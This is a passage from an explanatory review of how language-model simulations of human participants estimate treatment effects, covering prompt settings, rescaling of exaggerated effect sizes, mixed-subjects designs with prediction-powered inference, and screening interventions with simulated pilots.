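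Liu and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with one model, Gemma 4 26b, and found no consistent effect on agreement. Averaged over the four prompts, concordance was 0.16, 0.17, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.13 from the lowest temperature to the highest. It varied much more for individual prompts. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, concordance for the prompt with no identity fell from 0.226, the highest of the four, to 0.033, the lowest. Concordance for the backstory prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.245, the highest of the four at 1.0.

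The best persona for this model therefore depended on the temperature, so the comparison of the four prompts, all run at 1.0, may not hold at other temperatures. Some of the variation is probably noise. *HumanStudy-Bench* reports an agreement score of 0.387 for this model with backstories at a temperature of 1.0 in its main results, but 0.426 for the same settings in its temperature test. That gap of 0.039 is larger than the average gain from demographics.

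Concordance can stay flat even though, as noted earlier, raising the temperature shrinks Cohen's *d* in most studies. Concordance depends heavily on the order of the effects, and extra randomness gives a model no information about which effects should be large.

### Mixing several models

Different models make different errors, so a sample drawn from several of them might be more accurate than a sample from one. The two papers by Liu and colleagues report conflicting results. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, a mixture of all ten models did worse than single models, with an average agreement on existence of 0.327 against 0.397. In the companion paper, a mixture reached an agreement of 0.522 and a concordance of 0.192, and on each measure only one of the ten single models did better.

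Those rankings match the companion paper's single-model scores only for the prompt with no identity. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, the mixture with that prompt scored 0.27, so its agreement nearly doubled between the papers. The single-model average for the same prompt rose much less, from 0.38 to 0.46.

One likely reason is how the scores are averaged. *HumanStudy-Bench* averages agreement scores within each study on a log-odds scale, where a score *A* becomes ln(*A* ÷ (1 − *A*)), while the companion paper uses ordinary averages. On the log-odds scale, scores very close to 0 or 1 affect the average far more than other scores do. For example, if a simulation scores 0.9 on one test and 0.001 on another, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the log-odds average, converted back, is 0.09. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, the mixture's average on the four cognitive experiments was 0.01, which a few scores near 0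 could produce even if the mixture did well on other tests.

The two papers also mixed models differently. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each trial, so one participant's answers could come from several models. In the companion paper, each simulated participant came from a single model. This difference can change the effect size when a study compares two answers from the same person. Suppose every model rates the average student 0.63 points more comfortable with drinking than itself, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across participants. Cohen's *d* is then 1.26. If the models' general comfort levels also differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two ratings come from models picked separately, the standard deviation of the gap grows to 1.5 and *d* falls to 0.42.

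The papers also use different sets of hypotheses. Rescoring the first mixture by the second paper's rules would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring, but neither paper reports doing this.

There are two reasons to expect a mixture of models to improve effect sizes. Its raw effect is roughly the average of the models' raw effects, so some of their errors cancel out, as they can when researchers average over prompts. Differences between models also widen the spread of responses, which reduces inflated values of *d*. But this spread comes from differences between ten models and may not resemble the differences between people. GPT-5 Nano alone had a higher concordance (0.259) than the mixture with the same prompt, but a researcher without human results wouldn't know to pick it.

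### Playing a person or predicting one

Researchers can ask a model to answer as a person or to predict how that person would answer. A perfect model would respond differently to these two requests. If 70% of the people who fit a description say yes, the model should say yes 70% of the time when it answers as one of them, but every time when it predicts what one of them would say.

Asking for a probability avoids this problem. The model can answer 70% for each person, and the average is correct. But the predictions then have no spread, so the researcher has to calculate the standard deviation from the probability before working out *d*.

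It is hard to tell how much asking for a prediction matters. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers behaved more like real ones when the prompt asked for a prediction, but that prompt also explained how the prices were chosen. Park and colleagues also asked for predictions, and most of their simulated effects were still several times too large.

### One version or both

Benomar and colleagues tested whether the model should see one version of a page or both, and whether it should answer yes or no or give a rating from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better version this often:

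| | One version at a time | Both versions together |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 16 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 17 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Seeing both versions of a page also helped Claude Haiku and Claude Opus on average, although in that setup these two models did better with yes/no answers than with ratings. A model that sees one version at a time may give both nearly the same rating, whereas a direct comparison makes the differences easier to notice.

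The comparison also changes the experiment, because visitors in an A/B test see only one version and usually don't know there is another. In the study of gifts, people who saw a scarf thought it more generous than other people thought a more expensive coat. Showing the two side by side would make the coat's higher price obvious, and the effect might disappear. A format that helps a model pick the better of two advertisements could therefore remove an effect that depends on people not comparing the options.

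Researchers also can't read the size of the difference as a human effect. They would need human data to convert a two-point gap between side-by-side ratings into a change in the share of visitors who click.

### Turning free text into ratings

Models asked to choose a number often pick the same one repeatedly. Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, let the model reply in its own words instead. A second program compares the reply with a reference sentence for each point on the scale, such as "I would definitely buy it" for 5. It then converts the similarities into probabilities, so a single reply might count as 40% a 4, 33% a 5 and 27% lower ratings.

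A test of this method used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ratings reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they repeat a survey, and their distributions looked much more like human ones than those from direct ratings did. However, the surveys measured how much people wanted to buy each product, not treatment effects.

The method can make Cohen's *d* look more human without making the simulated people more varied. Suppose every participant in one condition writes "I might buy it" and every participant in the other writes "I'd probably buy it". If the model had given these answers as ratings of 3 and 4, the raw effect would be 1 point, the standard deviation would be 0 and *d* would be infinite. Now suppose the conversion produces these probabilities:

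| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I might buy it" | 0% | 16% | 40% | 32% | 12% | 3.4 |
| "I'd probably buy it" | 0% | 7% | 20% | 40% | 33% | 4.0 |

The raw effect is now 0.6 points, the standard deviation is 0.89 in both conditions and *d* is 0.67. That is a plausible size for a human effect, but all the variation came from the conversion, because every simulated participant in a condition wrote the same sentence. Different reference sentences would give a different *d*. A researcher can check whether variation comes from the conversion by measuring how much the replies differ before converting them.

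### Forecasting the effect directly

A researcher can also ask the model to predict the effect size without simulating participants. GPT-4 did this about as well as human experts in the 2024 study by Lippert and colleagues. In a second study, volunteers from a university pool made better forecasts when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

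A forecast in raw units avoids the problem of uniform answers because it doesn't require dividing by a standard deviation. But it provides no individual answers, so a researcher can't examine the spread of responses or rerun the analysis in another way. It may also depend more on memorization than a simulation does, since a model trained on text about an experiment can repeat the published result. If that result came from a small study and was inflated, the forecast will be inflated too.

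## Rescaling simulated effects and combining them with human data

No prompt reliably gives simulated effects the right size, but a researcher who has human results from earlier studies can correct the effects after running the simulation.

### Estimating a correction factor

The simplest correction is rescaling. The researcher collects studies with known human results, simulates all of them with one agent design, and regresses the human effects on the simulated ones. They then simulate the new study and multiply the simulated effect by the slope. They regress human effects on simulated ones, rather than the reverse, because they will have only the simulated effect for a new study.

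Suppose the health agency has already tested five messages on people, with these effects in percentage points:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Human effect | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Rescaled effect | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The slope of a line through zero is the sum of the products of simulated and human effects divided by the sum of the squared simulated effects, or 116 ÷ 220 = 0.53. Rescaling cuts the typical error (the root mean squared difference from the human effects) from 3.3 points to 1.0. If a sixth message has a simulated effect of 7 points, its predicted human effect is about 3.7 points.

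Rescaling improves the estimates only on average. The estimate for message 1 was exactly right before rescaling and is now about half the human effect. The typical error of 1.0 is also too low, because the agency tested the factor on the same five messages it used to calculate it. If the agency leaves out each message in turn and predicts its effect from the other four, the typical error is 1.3.

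For the survey experiments in their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues cut the typical error of GPT-4's simulated effects from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points by multiplying the effects by 0.56. The twofold exaggeration that Bickley describes suggests a similar factor, about a half, for the final archive.

If 0.56 is the slope from regressing human effects on simulated ones, and the correlation is 0.85, the simulated effects had about 1.5 times the spread of the human effects, rather than 1.8 times (1/0.56). Multiplying the simulated effects by 0.66 would be enough to match the human spread. The further reduction to 0.56 accounts for the imperfect correlation.

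### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling leaves the order and direction of effects unchanged, so a message that the simulation wrongly ranks first stays first.

The correlation also limits how accurate the sizes can become. A fitted line accounts for a share of the variance in human effects equal to the squared correlation, so the typical error that remains is

remaining error = √(1 − correlation²) × spread of human effects

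For three of the earlier comparisons, this gives:

| | Correlation | Remaining error, as a share of the human spread |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments, GPT-4 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Psychology and management, GPT-4 | 0.457 (rank) | 89% |
| Twelve classic experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.313 | 95% |

Always guessing the average human effect, without any simulation, would give an error of 100%. At a correlation of 0.313, even the best-fitting line removes only 5% of that error. Halving the error would require a correlation of about 0.87.

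Even when simulated and human effects correlate at 0.85, the prediction for a single study is rough. If human effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a rescaled effect of 3 points has a 95% range of about −1 to 7.

Rescaled effects also vary less than human ones, because their spread equals the human spread multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.313, their spread is less than a third of the human spread. The fitted line therefore predicts a value close to the average for every study and will miss most of the unusually large effects.

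### Does a factor carry over to new studies?

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* sets out two assumptions that a correction learned from past experiments relies on. Comparability means that the relation between the model's predictions and people's behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Surrogacy means that the model's prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects people's response.

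Surrogacy fails when the model's input leaves out part of the treatment that affects the outcome. Suppose a new version of a web page has a better headline but takes two seconds longer to load. A model given only the text will predict more clicks, but the delay will make some visitors leave. A correction factor estimated from past experiments can't fix this error, because the model's prediction doesn't depend on the delay.

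There is reason to doubt that experiments are comparable even within a single study. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both surveys and interviews, the factor needed to scale its Cohen's *d* to the human value was 0.51 for the blame experiment, 0.14 for fairness, 0.17 for conflict and 0.20 for power. All four experiments used the same model, prompt design and sample of people. A researcher who estimated a factor of 0.17 from the last three would have predicted a *d* of 0.14 for blame, a third of the human effect.

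The differences are probably larger across studies. The reverse slope was about 0.2 for both the twelve classic experiments and the psychology and management archive, compared with 0.56 for survey experiments. Part of that gap arises because the survey slope applies to raw effects and the other two apply to standardised ones. A slope for one measure can't be used to rescale the other unless simulated and human answers vary equally within conditions.

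Another model needs its own factor too. Gemma 2 underestimated the effect of accuracy labels on headlines, so multiplying its estimate by 0.56 would have increased the error. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice, so even a model with the same name may need a new factor.

The best protection against a rescaling factor that fails on a new study is to estimate it from similar studies and test it on a whole group of studies left out of the regression. If a factor estimated from experiments on taxes and immigration also works for experiments on vaccines, it has a better chance of working on a new topic. Leaving out single findings is a weaker test, because other findings from the same experiment remain in the regression.

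### How exaggeration affects sample size

A human study planned from an uncorrected simulated effect can have too few participants to detect the true effect. The rule of thumb of 16/*d*² people per group rounds up 15.7/*d*², where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect). If the true *d* is 0.2, the study needs 393 people per group. The table shows what happens when the researcher plans from a simulated effect instead. The 4.9 in the last row is the median exaggeration for Claude Opus 5.5 with surveys and interviews.

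| Effect used for planning | *d* | People per group | Real power |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.20 | 393 | 80% |
| Exaggerated 2 times, then multiplied by 0.56 | 0.22 | 313 | 71% |
| Exaggerated 2 times | 0.40 | 99 | 29% |
| Exaggerated 4.9 times | 0.98 | 17 | 9% |

With 17 people per group, the study will probably not detect the effect, and the researcher may drop a treatment that works. A significant result would also be misleading, because the standard error of *d* is about 0.34, so only estimates beyond about 0.7, at least three times the true effect, are significant. A researcher who got one would think it roughly confirmed the simulated 0.98.

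Rescaling helps a lot when the exaggeration is consistent, as the second row shows. When it isn't consistent, the researcher should plan for either the low end of the range around the rescaled effect or the smallest effect worth having. The second option requires no simulation.

### Can a validated simulation replace people?

Many researchers hope to skip the human study once a model has reproduced human results in related experiments. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic and argue that it can't support confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed in advance. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they give two conditions that would justify using simulated answers in place of human ones.

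The first is that the model's training data contain none of the experiments from the set the researcher wants to generalise to. Otherwise, the model may do well on the validation experiments because it was trained on them, and worse on new ones. Most companies don't publish the training data of their largest models, so researchers often can't check this, and few try. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues tested the model's predictions on new scenarios.

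The second condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is analysing, and high accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose 50% of people say yes without a message and 60% with it, and a model predicts 90% of individual answers correctly in each group. If all its errors in the first group are people who said yes, and all its errors in the second are people who said no, it predicts 40% and 70%, which turns a 10-point effect into a 30-point one. If it had instead been wrong about 10% of the people who gave each answer in both groups, the predicted effect would have been 8 points.

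Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but the regression estimate based on them was biased by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Checking the second condition requires human answers from the new study, and a researcher who has enough of those hardly needs the simulation. This argument is sound, but it shows only that validation gives no guarantee, not that the errors in a given case will be large.

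Ordinary human samples aren't guaranteed to give representative results either. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated participants to people researchers recruit cheaply on online labour markets. Political scientists came to accept such samples after repeated checks showed that treatment effects in them resembled those in more representative samples. Researchers could come to trust simulated participants through the same kind of checks.

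The comparison between simulations and cheap human samples has a limit, which Zhu and colleagues make clear by separating two requirements. The simulated people must resemble the population, and the treatment must affect the model's answers as it affects people's. Cheap human samples raise doubts mostly about the first requirement, while simulations raise doubts about both, and the effect sizes so far give little reason to dismiss doubts about the second.

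A narrower kind of validation does support generalising. A researcher can define a complete set of scenarios, such as every combination of player numbers and budgets in a bargaining game, draw some at random, and test those on people. Hullman and colleagues explain that the model's accuracy on the random draw is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate applies only to that set, and individual effects can still be biased when average accuracy is good.

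### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

If the new study needs some human answers anyway, the researcher can use them to correct the simulated ones. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes combining a human sample, treated as the gold standard, with a larger number of model predictions that may or may not be informative. The method builds on prediction-powered inference, a general technique for adding cheap predictions to expensive measurements without letting errors in the predictions bias the result.

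The researcher needs three sets of numbers: the answers of a human sample, the model's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for many other people from the same population who never take part. To estimate an average answer, the formula is

combined average = human average − λ × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for the others)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the predictions count. Subtracting the combined average in one condition from that in the other gives the formula for a treatment effect:

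**combined effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the same people − simulated effect for the others)**

Suppose 200 people rate their trust in vaccines from 1 to 7, half of them after reading a message, and the model makes predictions for them and for 20,000 others:

| | With message | Without message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of 200 people | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Predictions for those people | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
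| Predictions for 20,000 others | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

With λ = 1, the combined effect is 0.3 − (1.2 − 1.1), or 0.2. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.25.

The model exaggerates the effect about fourfold, but the exaggeration is in both the 1.2 and the 1.1, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.1 arises because the model predicted slightly higher trust for the people who happened to read the message than for others reading the same text. The message group therefore probably contained, by chance, some unusually trusting people, and the formula removes part of this chance difference from the human estimate.

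When λ = 1, the terms can be rearranged as 1.1 + (0.3 − 1.2). The part in brackets, −0.9, is the human correction term. It measures how wrong the simulated effect is for the people whose real answers the researcher has, and adding it to 1.1 applies the same correction to the large simulated sample.

If λ is 0, the model's predictions drop out of the formula, leaving the ordinary human estimate. Researchers choose the λ that makes the standard error smallest, so in large samples the combined estimate is at least as precise as the human estimate. When the model predicts badly, the best λ is close to 0 and the predictions barely affect the combined estimate.

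The method has assumptions of its own:

- The additional profiles must come from the same population as the human sample, or the researcher must reweight them to match. If the model predicts a larger effect for young people and the additional profiles are too young, the combined effect will be too large.
- The model must not have trained on the human answers in the study. Otherwise, its errors for those people would be unusually small, and the correction would be too small for everyone else.
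- The researcher must use the same model and prompt for both sets of predictions.
- The human sample must be large enough to estimate the correction. Unbiasedness is a property of the method over many samples, and Hullman and colleagues warn that no method guarantees a correct estimate from one finite sample.

Other methods use the human sample to learn how the model's error depends on the person and the text, then correct each simulated answer before averaging. These can work well too, but only if the researcher models the error accurately.

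### Why the gain depends on predicting individuals

For an average, with *n* people, *N* additional predictions and the best λ, the combined estimate is as precise as one from a purely human sample of this size:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*² × *N* ÷ (*n* + *N*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual answers within a condition. With 100 people and an unlimited number of predictions, the formula gives:

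| Correlation with individual answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The correlation across findings, such as the 0.85 for the survey archive, is easy to confuse with this one, but it doesn't directly affect the gain. Suppose a simulation gets every treatment effect exactly right but gives everyone in a condition the same answer. Its average prediction is then the same for the human sample as for the others, so the term in brackets is zero and the combined estimate equals the human estimate. A simulation that exaggerates every effect fivefold can be more useful here, as long as it predicts which people in each condition will give high answers.

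Evidence so far suggests that the gains are small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study that used two large social surveys and 100 human responses, in which the effective sample size grew by up to 14%.

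Better models should predict individuals more accurately, but only up to a point, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Experimental treatments also make prediction harder. Claude Opus 5.5's answers were much more uniform in the five experiments than on survey questions, which suggests that it was poor at predicting how people's reactions would differ.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, show how better predictions can increase precision. They generated artificial data with a true effect of 0.3, answers from 200 people and predictions for 1,000 others. Using the human answers alone, they estimated an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.133. Their most flexible method gave about 0.18 with a standard error of 0.096, which improved precision as much as nearly doubling the human sample would.

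In that method, the model predicts each additional person's answer both with and without the treatment. People whose predicted answer is high in one condition tend to have a high one in the other, so taking the difference between the two predictions cancels much of the variation between people. The method also uses a separate λ for each condition, in case the model predicts one condition better than the other.

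In an example from the same tutorial, a researcher has $5,000, each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. If the researcher spends the whole budget on human answers, the study has 1,000 participants and a standard error of 0.0595. The recommended design is to recruit 970 people and make two predictions for each of 7,500 others. Its expected standard error is 0.0431, which a human-only study would need about 1,900 people to match.

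The saving depends on how well the artificial predictions correlate with the artificial answers. Van Loon and Kanopka made the predictions by adding noise to the answers, and the correlations are about 0.77 with treatment and 0.64 without. If the correlation were 0.35, as the moral dilemmas imply, the effective sample size would be only about 1,090, and the predictions would save the researcher roughly $450. That may not be worth the added complexity, though a 9% gain could be in a large health trial.

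Researchers may not need the additional simulated people. In a randomised experiment, they can have the model predict how each participant would answer without the treatment, then include that prediction in an ordinary regression, as they would age or an earlier score. If the treatment group happens to have higher predictions, the regression adjusts for the imbalance. In a large experiment, the gain in precision is about the same as from prediction-powered inference with unlimited predictions. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* that using AI predictions to reduce variance requires no new estimators.

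### Pilots and the choice of interventions

Simulations don't need to be as accurate when researchers will test the result on people anyway. A simulated pilot can reveal that a question is ambiguous, that a survey sends some respondents to the wrong page, or that two treatments are too similar. It can also replace some small human pilots, which are often too noisy to show which version of a treatment is best.

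Choosing among treatments requires much less accuracy than estimating their effects. Suppose the human effects of the agency's ten messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the agency knew these effects exactly, the two messages it picked would be on average 1.27 points better than the average message. With a simulation, the expected advantage is 1.27 points times the correlation between simulated and human effects, or 1.1 points at a correlation of 0.85 and 0.4 points at 0.313. At 0.313, the simulation removes only 5% of the error in the effect sizes but still captures 31% of the possible gain, and it costs very little.

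This is the strongest case for simulated experiments, but it depends on how well simulated and human effects correlate among the ten messages. That correlation could be much lower than in an archive of varied studies, and if it is zero, the agency would do no better than choosing at random. The winning message's simulated effect will also tend to be more exaggerated than the others', because messages with overestimated effects are more likely to rank first, so the agency shouldn't use that effect to plan its sample size.

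Statistical significance is a much worse way to screen treatments. Hullman and colleagues point out that in exploratory research most candidate effects are absent or small, so even a slight bias in the model can produce many false positives. In Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 simulations, about 91% of the main effects that were significant in the human data were also significant in the simulation, but so were 72% of those that were not significant in the human data. If 10 of 100 candidate treatments work and the same rates apply, GPT-4 would flag about 74, of which about 9 would work. Screening would therefore raise the share of working treatments only from 10% to 12%.

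The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, except when the effect is small. In four simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, Manning and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. According to Hullman and colleagues, the two incorrect predictions were for some of the smaller effects.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulations could also help choose treatments for group experiments, which are especially expensive because several people must take part at once. They used GPT-4o to rerun three foreign-policy experiments. The first described the same policies as gains or losses, the second varied the deaths in a military incident, and the third varied who had proposed an agreement. The simulated participants discussed each case either as equals or as advisers to a leader. Treatment effects in the simulated and human groups had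 the same direction in five of six comparisons.

That is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin flips would match at least five of six directions 11% of the time. In the original human study, group discussion didn't significantly weaken the effects found in individuals. A researcher who assumed that groups respond like individuals might therefore have predicted the directions equally well without simulating any discussion. When Zhu and colleagues added the predictions to a human sample in which some groups were overrepresented, the estimate improved only in some cases.

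Simulations may also work better alongside human judgement than in place of it. Bickley reports that, in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The study also tested a harmful use of GPT-4, identifying the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to rank existing ones.

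A research team can learn how far to trust simulated rankings in its own field only by comparing them with later human results. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely report how they used simulations to choose a study and what the human participants then did. These reports would be most informative if they included a few treatments that the simulation ranked low, because a laboratory that tests only the top-ranked treatments never finds out whether it missed others that work.
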